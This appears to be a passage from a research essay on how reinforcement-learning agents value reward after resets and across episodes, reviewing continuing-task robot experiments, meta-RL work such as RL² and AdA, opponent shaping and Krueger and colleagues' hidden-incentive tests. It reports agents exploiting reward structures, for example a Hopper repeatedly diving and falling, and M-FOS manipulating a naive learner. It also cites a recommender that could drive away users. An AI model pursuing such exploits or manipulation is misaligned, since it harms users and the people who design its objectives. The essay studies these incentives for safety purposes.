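Some researchers working on simulated robots had a different reason to count reward after a reset. They wanted to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Hisaki and Ono (2024) point out in *RVI-SAC* that if a robot fell, could not get up and received zero reward forever after, its long-run average would be zero however well it had walked. They therefore treated a fall as a step that returns the robot to its starting position and incurs a penalty. Zhang and Ross (2021) had done the same in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, with a penalty of 100.

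Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran the broadest test of this change in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They converted five MuJoCo robot tasks and six Atari games into continuing tasks by removing the time limits and treating each remaining reset as an ordinary transition. A robot that fell or flipped over lost 10 points and started again. In the Atari games, the agent lost 1 point for each life it lost, and the game restarted when all lives were gone.

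They then trained the same algorithms on the same tasks with the return stopping at each reset, and tested both sets of policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version of the tasks. Training differed only in how reward after a reset was treated. The table gives some of the results, including two exceptions. SAC and TD3 are actor-critic methods that learn from stored experience.

| Task and algorithm | Reward per step: return continues | Reward per step: return stops | Resets: return continues | Resets: return stops |
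|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4.59 | 5.40 | 22.3 | 2.3 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.085 | 0.046 | 24.8 | 10.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | 0.031 | 0.033 | 77.8 | 29.5 |

In most cases, the policies trained on continuing returns earned more reward per step and caused more resets. In an extreme case, the SAC Humanoid fell about once every 61 steps, compared with about once every 7,000 for its episodic counterpart. The penalty of 10 points per fall averaged only 0.16 per step, much less than the 1.85 the agent gained. Wan and colleagues suggest that the agents took more aggressive actions, which yield high reward but often end in a fall.

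The Breakout agent lost its games more than twice as often but earned no more reward. When the return includes reward earned after a reset, dying reduces the return less, so an agent may do less to avoid dying even when dying brings no extra reward.

In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained the Hopper, the one-legged robot that had earlier learned to dive forward just before its time limit. They used a continuing return and the original reward, which had no penalty for falling. In most runs, the Hopper earned more per step than the episodic agent but less than 1,000 points between resets, which it could have got by standing still. They explain that a dive is faster than a hop, so an agent can maximise its average reward by repeatedly diving, falling and being put back on its foot. The earlier Hopper dived because reward after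 the time limit didn't count, whereas this one could dive because reward after a reset did count and the reset carried no penalty.

To make the Hopper hop again, the researchers removed the constant reward for staying upright and subtracted 500 points for each fall. The agent then did about as well as one trained on ordinary episodes.

### The price of a reset

Wan and colleagues also compared penalties of 1 and 100 on the five robots. The higher penalty usually reduced the number of resets, and the reward per step, excluding the penalty, was often about the same and sometimes higher. When the Humanoid was trained with SAC, its resets fell from 215 to 2 while its reward barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61. With TD3, its resets fell from 275 to 6 and its reward rose from 6.21 to 7.78. One exception was the four-legged Ant trained with DDPG, which earned much less under the higher penalty and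 fell slightly more often.

A Humanoid that hardly ever fell could earn nearly as much reward as one that fell constantly, so most of those falls added little reward. The one that hardly ever fell also earned more than the episodic Humanoid, which fell about as rarely but earned only 6.16 per step. Tolerating more falls therefore cannot explain the whole advantage of the continuing return.

Part of the explanation may be that an episodic return penalizes falls heavily. A Humanoid earning 6 points per step with γ = 0.99 has about 600 points of discounted future reward. If the return stops when the Humanoid falls, it loses all 600, six times the highest penalty in the comparison. The agent may therefore learn a more cautious gait than it needs.

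A robot can learn to avoid falling even when its training counts the reward earned after a fall. Zhang and Ross trained a Humanoid to maximise its average reward, and in all ten runs it then moved for 10,000 steps without falling. Agents trained with a discounted method lasted a median of about 450 steps. The size of the reset penalty made little difference to their results. Hisaki and Ono had the program adjust the penalty to keep resets below a set frequency, so they did not have to choose its size.

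### Giving the agent a reset button

In another version of the robot tasks, Wan and colleagues removed the automatic resets and let the agent decide when to start again. Each action included an extra number between 0 and 1 that set the probability of a reset at that step. A robot that had fallen over could lie there until the agent reset it.

This is close to a direct test of whether an agent can learn to value a fresh start, since the extra number only triggers a reset. In many cases the agents earned about as much as with automatic resets, and sometimes more. The half-cheetah trained with DDPG chose to reset about 100 times in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 13.15 per step, compared with about 2 resets and 11.47 per step under the automatic rule.

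The Humanoid did much worse with the button under every algorithm. With DDPG it restarted on average every third step and earned 4.10 per step, less than random movements earned with automatic resets. Wan and colleagues attributed this to the Humanoid's large range of possible positions, which now included all the ones on the ground. They also had to reduce the randomness used for exploration in the reset probability, because an amount that is harmless in a leg movement would have interrupted the run repeatedly.

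### Learning with no resets at all

Agents did worst on several tasks when they were never reset. Wan and colleagues compared training without resets to training with random resets on five robot tasks in which a robot can in principle recover from any position. The chance of a reset at each step was 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, and they reported the best result of the three, which slightly favours resets. Random resets raised SAC's advantage over a random policy by 1,384% in a swimming task, 201% in a standing-up task and 150% in the Ant task. They made almost no difference in two tasks that involved moving an arm or pushing an object.

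The robot that had to stand up spent long periods stuck near the ground, and a reset got it out. The swimmer's problem was one of its inputs, the angle of its front segment, which could grow without limit and drifted to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, over a million steps. The network kept receiving values it had not received before, although the robot's shape was nothing new. When the researchers wrapped the angle to stay within one turn, SAC's advantage over a random policy grew roughly elevenfold, still without resets.

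Farrahi and Mahmood found much the same with a simulated arm that had to reach a series of targets. Without a reset every 50 steps, it learned slowly or not at all in most runs, and it often stayed motionless at its joint limit. Making the policy more random whenever its performance stalled solved the problem, and so did adding the bonus from random network distillation. Resets seem to have helped mainly by exposing the agent to more of its environment. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026), random resets gave no benefit in the standard version of MountainCar, a simple driving task, because the agent could reliably find the goal without them.

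These difficulties are separate from the question of which rewards the return counts. The arm and the swimmer already had returns that never stopped. Like the reset-free robots that got a peg stuck beside its box, they lacked the variety of experience that a reset provides.

### What the new value was attached to

A standard algorithm can learn the value of what follows a reset without any change to how it represents the world, and the agent needs no concept of an episode or of being in training. If reward after a reset counts, the next state in the learning target when a robot falls is the robot standing at the start. That pose has occurred thousands of times in training, so the algorithm already has a rough estimate of the reward that follows it. The training data and the policy would be the same if the simulator had a trapdoor that dropped the robot back at the start line.

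As in Huang's model, the agent could hasten or delay the next episode but could not improve it in advance. Curiosity is a partial exception, because exploring a room in one game lowers the bonus for that room in later games. An agent could in theory benefit from leaving some rooms for later games, but its inputs did not show how much novelty was left, so it would have had little basis for such a plan.

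In Carlsmith's terms, these experiments lengthened the incentivized episode. An agent has a beyond-episode goal only if it cares about something that training did not count. Training penalised a curious Breakout agent for ignoring the opening of the next game, so valuing that opening was not a beyond-episode goal, even though the current game had ended. The discount still limited how far ahead the agent looked.

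## Experiments that kept memory across resets

The agents trained on reward earned after a reset usually had no memory of the game they had just finished. From 2016 onwards, other researchers also kept the hidden state across resets, so an agent could use in its second attempt what it had found out in its first. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning because training improves the agent's ability to learn a new task from its own experience.

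### Several episodes of one task

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts. The program picked a maze at random and ran the agent in it for a fixed number of episodes. After each episode the agent went back to a starting position, but the walls and the target stayed in place. Duan and colleagues call a series of episodes in the same task a trial. The program cleared the hidden state only when a trial ended, and then picked a new maze.

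At each step the RL² network received the current state, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that was 1 if an episode had just ended. Unlike DQN's network, it needs the reward and the flag as inputs because it has to use them to learn which actions lead to reward in the current task.

The agent's hidden state persisted through every reset within a trial. The weights stayed fixed during each trial, and an ordinary policy-gradient method updated them after a large batch of trials. The agent could therefore store what it learned about a particular maze only in the hidden state, while the weights held what was useful across mazes. The name RL² refers to this arrangement, in which a slow learning algorithm trains a network that does its own fast learning.

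The return also included rewards from across resets. It was the discounted sum of all rewards in the trial, with γ = 0.99, so a reward in the second episode could raise the probability of an action taken in the first.

### Why a bad first episode can pay

A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is the simplest task in which keeping memory across episodes matters. The agent chooses one of several arms and receives a reward, and its choice changes nothing else. Each pull counts as an episode.

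Suppose there are two arms, and the left one always gives a reward of 1. The right one always gives 3 in a quarter of all tasks and always gives 0 in the rest. The agent cannot tell in advance which kind of task it has, so an untested right arm gives 0.75 on average, and the agent should pull left if only the current pull counts.

Now let the trial last ten pulls, with no discounting. Pulling left every time earns 10. An agent that tries the right arm first earns 0.75 on average from that pull, and then knows which arm is better. Each later pull is worth

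¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5

on average, so the whole trial is worth 0.75 + 9 × 1.5 = 14.25. The agent gives up a quarter of a point on the first pull and gains half a point on each of the other nine.

The gain requires both the longer return and the memory, as the best possible average score in each case makes clear:

| | Return stops after each pull | Return covers all ten pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state cleared after each pull | 10 | 10 |
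| Hidden state kept | 10 | 14.25 |

An agent with memory but a short return never tries the right arm, because the first pull gets no credit for what it reveals. A longer return doesn't help an agent without memory, because it has to follow the same rule on every pull, and the best such rule is to pull left.

Training may still fail to find the better plan. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) points out that sacrificing immediate reward to explore raises the total return only if the agent reliably makes good use of what it finds, which an agent early in training does not. Suppose that after testing the right arm, the agent picks the better arm with probability p on each later pull. Each later pull is then worth 0.25 + 1.25p on average, and testing the right arm beats always pulling left only if p is above about 0.62. Below that, exploring lowers the return, so training pushes the agent to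 stop exploring, and it never gets the practice it needs. The paper proposes training two policies. One aims to maximize reward in its own episode, and the other explores and is rewarded only for how much its discoveries help the first.

### What the RL² agents learned

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several hand-designed methods on bandits in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The Gittins index, which they had to approximate, is optimal for an endless run of pulls with discounted rewards. The greedy method always pulls the arm with the best record so far. The figures are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

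| Arms | Pulls | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With arms drawn this way, and with each arm's record starting at one success and one failure, the greedy method earns the highest expected reward on every pull, given what it has seen so far. An agent with perfect memory should act the same way if its return stops after each pull. Apart from differences in how ties are broken, another method can beat the greedy method over a trial only by sometimes choosing an arm with a lower expected reward to learn more about it. RL² earned 6.4 more points than the greedy method over 100 pulls, which is good evidence that it had learned to give up reward in one episode to earn more in later ones.

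With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² performed much worse than the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could evidently carry out the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. Discounting may have contributed to the shortfall, since with γ = 0.99 a reward 500 pulls away counts for less than a hundredth as much as an immediate one.

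RL² showed a similar pattern in small random worlds with ten states and five actions, where each episode lasted ten steps. It beat every hand-designed method when it had 10 episodes per world (156.2 points against 150.2 for the next best) but not when it had 100 (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

In the mazes, the agent received only images from its own position. It trained on small mazes, with two episodes in each. In new small mazes, it took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of mazes the second route was no longer than the first. The agent did not improve further when it got five episodes, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures are from the best training run, and runs with different starting weights did much worse.

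The maze results are clear evidence of memory across a reset, but not of agents giving up reward in the first episode to do better in the second. Finding the target quickly is the best strategy for the first episode, and it also provides the information needed for the second.

### A belief about the task

The maze scores alone cannot settle what the hidden state carried from one episode to the next. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that it carries a belief about which task the agent is in. By a belief they mean a probability for each possible task, which the agent revises after every reward:

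new belief in a task ∝ old belief × probability of that reward in that task

In the two-armed example, the agent starts with a belief of ¼ that the right arm is the good one. If it pulls right and gets a reward of 3, the belief rises to 1, and if it gets 0, the belief falls to 0.

To test the idea, Alver and Precup trained a second agent, called RL¹. They cleared its hidden state at every reset, but from the second episode onwards they added the task's identity to its inputs. If the RL² agent's memory held useful information beyond the task's identity, RL¹ should have done worse.

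The two agents performed similarly in both tests. The first test was a bandit in which one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. Over ten pulls, both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5, which is the most an agent can expect if it has to guess on the first pull. In the second test, each agent had two episodes to find a goal at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched in the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second. They also learned at a similar speed.

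Alver and Precup conclude that their hypothesis is true. The experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that knowing the task was enough to do as well as RL² in two worlds with two tasks each. Alver and Precup did not examine the hidden state, which might have held other information that did not affect the score.

One candidate is the number of episodes left. In the bandit with a risky right arm, testing that arm is worthwhile on the first pull but not on the tenth, when it is too late to use the result. An agent given its full beliefs but not the number of the current pull cannot distinguish the two cases. The two 2021 tests did not require counting episodes, because searching for the better arm or the goal never carried a penalty.

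The belief account does explain some failures. Alver and Precup cite an RL² agent that learned to steer a simulated four-legged robot forwards but could not adapt when the task was to go backwards. The agent had never trained on that task, so it had not learned to recognise it.

### The Adaptive Agent and the number of runs left

RL² worked less well on harder problems. On several sets of simulated robot tasks, it improved a little at first and then hardly at all, according to Hoppmann and Scholz's review of later research, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Later designs changed the memory. VariBAD trained a separate part of the network to estimate a probability distribution over tasks and passed that distribution explicitly to the policy. TrMRL replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which can access individual earlier steps instead of compressing them all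 into one hidden state. Newer hierarchical designs add a layer that compares whole episodes with one another.

The largest project of this kind is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*) trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. An episode lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and a trial had one to six episodes. (The paper uses "trial" and "episode" the other way round. Here, an episode is one run and a trial is a series of runs.) At each reset the objects returned to their starting places, but the agent kept its memory, and the discount factor applied as on any other step.

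Many of the tasks have hidden rules. In one, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates one. Bringing the wrong pair together destroys both objects, and the agent can no longer succeed in that episode. The reset restores the objects, so the agent can use what it learned from a failed experiment in the next episode. *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, the project's companion website, describes four tasks that look identical on the first step, so the agent can find out which one it is in only by trying things.

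AdA did better with more episodes in over 80% of the 1,000 held-out test tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its scores rose with practice about as steeply as those of human players, or more steeply. Each person attempted each task only once, because the researchers could not clear a person's memory and test them again with a different number of episodes, as they could with AdA.

Agents trained on longer trials kept improving for longer. Those trained on trials of up to six episodes stopped improving after about 13 episodes. When the researchers raised the maximum to 24 episodes and lengthened the memory to match, the agents kept improving over trials of more than half an hour. Lengthening the memory without lengthening the training trials made no difference.

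At every step, AdA's network also received the number of episodes left in the trial, the time left in the current episode and the time until the last episode began. AdA could therefore represent future episodes, whereas OpenAI Five's clock covered only the current game. AdA also had an incentive to represent them, since the value of an experiment depends on how many chances remain to use the result.

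It is harder to tell how much reward AdA gave up in early episodes, because the Adaptive Agents Team scored only the last episode of each trial. When a trial had only one episode, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes. This result would be expected if AdA gave up reward to explore only when later episodes could benefit, but also if exploring never reduced its reward much in these tasks.

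### Erasing a robot hand's memory

In RL², the agent keeps its memory when the environment resets. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers tried the reverse with the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. They erased its memory in the middle of a run and left the environment as it was.

The researchers had trained the hand's policy, which included an LSTM, in simulations with widely varying physics, including the cube's size and weight and the strength of gravity. The policy received none of these values and had to infer them from the way the cube moved. To see whether it did, the researchers ran 10,000 simulated tests in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, with no change to the policy's weights.

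The researchers reset the hidden state after the 10th flip and again after the 30th. The next flip took clearly longer, and the hand returned to its earlier speed over the following flips. The time lost was less than the original 1.6 seconds, which the researchers attribute to the cube already sitting well in the hand. The reset almost never made the hand drop the cube. Since the weights, the cube and the physics stayed the same, the lost time measures the hidden state's contribution.

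In another version of the test, the researchers kept the hand's memory but changed the physics. The hand was then more likely to fail than after losing its memory, probably because it continued making movements that had suited the cube before the change.

The researchers also trained small networks to predict physical properties from the hidden state. At the start of a run, these networks did little better than chance at predicting whether the cube was larger than average, but within a few seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy for the cube's weight stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because weight matters less for turning a cube's faces. This is more direct evidence for the belief account than the scores of RL¹, because it shows that the hidden state itself contained information about the cube that the hand needed to turn it.

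### A memory table that outlives the game

An agent can also keep records of earlier games and consult them while it plays. Neural episodic control, which DeepMind researchers introduced for Atari games in 2017, works this way. The agent has a table for each action, and each entry pairs a compact description of a situation with an estimate of the return that followed when the agent took that action there. To choose a move, the agent finds the situations most similar to the current one in each table, averages their estimates and takes the action with the highest average.

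The tables persist from game to game and let the agent use a lucky discovery long before gradual weight changes would have had much effect. Unlike DQN's replay memory, they directly influence every move.

The table, however, stores ordinary episodic returns. A Breakout agent of this kind might repeat an opening that worked well in an earlier game. It would still have no reason to try an odd move just to fill a gap in the table, because the return for that move would not include any help the record gave in later games. This case corresponds to the lower left cell of the bandit table, where the agent remembers everything and still pulls left.

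### Steering how another agent learns

In model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), the agent's behaviour in one episode changes its environment in the next, because the environment includes another agent that is learning. In the experiments described so far, only the agent's knowledge changed between episodes.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested the method mainly on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1 point, and if both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. In a single round, a player always does 1 point better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An episode has many rounds, and each player sees the other's move from the previous round.

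The simplest opponent is a naive learner. After each episode it adjusts its policy by a small step in whatever direction would have raised its own return:

φ ← φ + α∇R

Here φ stands for the numbers that define the agent's policy, R for its return against the other player's latest policy, ∇R for the direction in which R rises fastest, and α for the step size. The agent treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, as most classical agents do.

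M-FOS plays 100 episodes against such an opponent and picks a new policy before each one. Its return is the sum of rewards over all 100 episodes, so training can favor a policy that scores lower now but makes the opponent easier to exploit later. M-FOS needs no model of the opponent's learning algorithm because it learns from the resulting rewards.

The table gives average points per round. LOLA is an earlier method that calculates how its own policy will affect the opponent's next update, but not later updates.

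| Players | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Two naive learners playing each other eventually defect almost all the time. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scores higher than it would if both players always cooperated, and the naive learner scores lower than it would if both always defected. According to Lu and colleagues, M-FOS begins with tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, so the naive learner finds that cooperating earns it more reward and shifts towards it. Once the opponent cooperates enough, M-FOS alternates between plain defection and a policy that gives the opponent just enough reason to keep cooperating. The naive learner changes its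 policy in steps too small to keep up with this switching.

When two M-FOS agents played each other, they cooperated, mostly by tit-for-tat. The researchers had to start by training each agent against naive learners and gradually replace those with the other M-FOS agent, because two such agents learning together from scratch can reach almost any outcome.

Of all the classical agents, M-FOS comes closest to using weight updates to its own advantage. It benefits entirely from how each episode changes a learner's policy before the next one, but that learner is the other player, and the designers built the task around changing that player's policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS also received the numbers defining both players' latest policies as input, whereas an ordinary agent cannot inspect even its own weights. In a harder coin-collecting game, its only information about the opponent's policy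 came from the opponent's play, and it still scored 44.26 points to the opponent's −24.62.

M-FOS gains nothing in this way from updates to its own network, because they come after the 100 episodes and its return includes no later rewards.

#### Shaping with and without memory

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2024), Khan, Willi and colleagues simplified the method. Their agent, Shaper, is a single recurrent network that keeps its hidden state from one episode to the next, much as in RL². Its opponents lose their hidden states at every reset but keep their updated weights. Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with the Good Shepherd, which also earns reward over the whole trial but has no memory of earlier episodes.

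In a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by moving around a grid, Shaper earned 22.44 points per episode and the Good Shepherd earned 16.16. But in the coin game, the Good Shepherd scored slightly higher, with 5.44 points to Shaper's 4.63. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the coin game is too easy a test, because simple strategies can shape an opponent in it.

In the bandit table, a longer return didn't help an agent without memory, because pulls have no lasting effect on the bandit and only the agent can retain anything from them. The Good Shepherd's score is an exception because the opponent learns, so its weights retain the effects of earlier episodes. An agent rewarded over the whole trial can therefore benefit from changing its opponent without remembering having done so.

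### The last episode of a trial

All of these trials ended. When an RL² trial ended, the program cleared the agent's hidden state and drew a new task. The return included only rewards from within the trial, just as DQN's included only rewards from within a game. The Adaptive Agent also lost its memory at the end of a trial, and M-FOS and Shaper faced a new opponent that their earlier play had not influenced.

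In the example with two arms, an agent that has somehow reached the tenth pull without testing the right arm should pull left. Testing the right arm is worth 0.75, pulling left is worth 1, and there is no eleventh pull in which to use the result. The end of the trial now limits the agent in the same way that the end of each episode limits an ordinary agent. The incentivized episode is the whole trial, so exploring for the sake of the next episode is not a beyond-episode goal. If the same two arms came back in the next trial, a test on the tenth pull could be valuable, but the agent would have forgotten the result and training would not have credited it for testing.

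## Tests of whether training rewards sacrifice for later episodes

The agents that tested unknown arms or shaped their opponents earned credit for reward in later episodes of the same trial, so training could directly favour an early sacrifice. A harder case is an agent whose return stops at the end of each episode even though its actions still affect the next one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) runs several learning algorithms on small tests of this case. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

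### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is "hidden". A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

Most machine learning models have an incentive to memorise the answers to the final test, because doing so would raise their scores. Researchers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. The done flag similarly hides any incentive for a Breakout agent to lose quickly to get a new wall of bricks.

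An agent can fail to pursue an incentive revealed to it because its network is too small, its training is too short or it is unlucky. An agent's failure to make sacrifices in a complicated game is therefore weak evidence that its training would not reward them. Krueger and colleagues made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A dilemma against one's own last move

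The main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. It chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on this choice and the last one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that cooperates with probability p earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, so one that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −0.5.

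Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so training counts only the current reward and each step is a separate episode. The world does not reset between these episodes, so the last action still affects the next reward. The agent receives no inputs, so it cannot tell what it did last. In most of the experiments, its whole policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

An agent passes the test if it mostly defects, because defecting shows that the algorithm ignored the next episode, as its designer intended. A learner that ignores later reward also has nothing to gain from changing its future inputs, for example by changing what its users like.

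### Why REINFORCE learns to defect

Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always passed, even though an agent that tends to cooperate keeps starting from the better row of the table and collecting higher rewards, which could strengthen whatever it is doing.

The update rule shows why this does not happen. If the agent cooperates with probability p, REINFORCE changes the log-odds of cooperating (which rise with p) by (1 − p) times the reward after cooperating, and by −p times the reward after defecting. Suppose p is 0.8 and the agent cooperated last time. Cooperating again earns 0 and changes nothing, while defecting earns 0.5 and changes the log-odds by −0.4. The agent defects 20% of the time, so the average change is −0.08.

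If the agent defected last time, cooperating earns −1 and changes the log-odds by −0.2, while defecting earns −0.5 and changes them by +0.4. Weighted by how often each action happens, the average change is again −0.16 + 0.08 = −0.08. The average push is therefore towards defection, and equally strong, after either a good or a bad start. A good start adds one point to the reward for either action, so on average it favours neither.

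### Selection among whole policies

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second round of selection that acts on the results of the first. They used population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). The method trains many agents in parallel. At intervals, agents that are doing badly copy the weights and settings, such as the learning rate, of agents that are doing well, and the program then randomly alters the copied settings.

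In the dilemma, each agent still learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0. Every T steps, the worst-scoring fifth of the population copied agents from the best-scoring fifth. An agent's score was its reward on the last of those T steps. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and small T, the agents often cooperated more than they defected.

An agent that cooperates 90% of the time earns an average of −0.05 on the last step of an interval, while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. The first agent earns more because it usually cooperated on the step before. REINFORCE compares two actions from the same starting point, but population-based training compares agents whose earlier actions gave them different starting points.

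The interval matters because the outer loop favours cooperation, while REINFORCE pushes agents towards defection. At a learning rate of 0.1, repeated average REINFORCE updates take an agent from 90% cooperation to 50% in about 270 steps. A short interval lets the outer loop copy cooperators before they learn to defect. The outer loop also tunes the learning rate, so it could favour agents that learn to defect more slowly.

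Because the agents started with random policies, a larger population was more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent to copy. Given the distribution used, the most cooperative of 10 agents typically starts at about 82% cooperation, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 96%.

#### Selection after every step

Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. This is puzzling, because the outer loop then counts no more reward than REINFORCE does. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, so its reward is probably higher.

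In one example, five agents always cooperate until one of them, A, switches to defecting. Copying is the only form of learning. The example describes the first two steps, and the rest of the table follows from the same rule.

| Step | A earns | B earns | Each of the others earns | What the lowest scorer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | B copies A and will defect |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A copies B, with no change |
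| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | A copies a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | A copies a cooperator, with no change |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | B copies a cooperator |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | B copies a cooperator, with no change |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All five are tied |

Defection spreads to one other agent and then dies out, because a defector scores well only on its first step. The same rule would not start cooperation among defectors, because a lone cooperator earns −1 on its first step and immediately copies a defector.

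To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with a second use of REINFORCE, which adjusted the policy to increase the total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1. So an outer loop can produce cooperation without population-based training if it counts reward over several steps.

A second test had no rewards or actions. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best guess for both was 0. But if it guessed above 0.5 for the second number, the first became perfectly predictable on the next step. Guessing that high added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduced the error later. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, but population-based training with a large population often failed it.

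### A Q-learner that kept cooperating

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop, in Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Q-learning usually picks the action with the highest estimated return. With γ = 0 and no inputs, the estimate for each action was the average of the rewards that had followed it so far. The agent picked randomly between the two actions on 10% of steps, so it took its preferred action 95% of the time.

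An action's long-run average payoff depends on which action the agent prefers. For example, if an agent cooperates 95% of the time, cooperating earns it an average of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1), or −0.05.

| | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mostly cooperates | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| The agent mostly defects | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting earns half a point more in both rows, so an agent that compared the two actions under the same conditions would defect. But the agent's estimate for each action combines rewards from both rows, and most of its experience of an action comes from stretches in which it repeats that action. This brings the estimate for cooperating closer to −0.05 and the estimate for defecting closer to −0.45, which makes cooperating look better.

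While the agent prefers cooperation, it seldom updates its estimate for defecting. The occasional random defection usually earns 0.5 and raises that estimate a little. Once it exceeds the estimate for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting. The agent earns 0.5 on the first step and −0.5 on each step after that, so the estimate for defecting falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. The first time it cooperates again, it earns −1, but the estimate for cooperating averages so many earlier rewards that one more hardly changes it. The two estimates can therefore stay close for a long time.

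The figures in the paper's appendix fit this account. In the runs that kept cooperating, the estimates for both actions were around −0.07. Since the average reward per step is minus half the share of defections, these estimates imply that the agent defected about 14% of the time, which matches the 80–90% cooperation that Krueger and colleagues observed. The estimates also imply that defections came in streaks averaging a little over two steps. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, compared with −0.45 and −0.95 in the table.

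The main text of the paper by Krueger and colleagues shows five runs, three of which kept cooperating, but only 10 of the full set of 30 did. The researchers had given the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −0.5, and fixed the starting state as if it had just cooperated. Without these two changes, the agent always learned to defect. Once cooperation had started, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

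Later theory suggests that such an agent does not strictly converge to cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an earlier proof that, in environments that respond directly to an agent's policy, agents that learn values cannot converge to a policy unless it is "ratifiable", which roughly means that it remains the best choice once the agent follows it. Mostly cooperating is not ratifiable in the dilemma, because it makes defecting worth 0.45. The two estimates keep overtaking each other, which looks like a failure to converge. *Commit to the Bit* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment, identifies a related difficulty. The hidden part of the state makes the errors in Q-learning's updates correlated, so the standard convergence proofs are hard to apply.

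### Rotating learners through copies of the world

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and every learner moves to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates leaves an extra point for the next learner to arrive. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

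Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p, and the previous occupants of its copies cooperated with probability q. Its average reward is then q − p/2 − 0.5. Its own cooperation now only lowers its score and raises its competitors' scores, so selection favours defectors.

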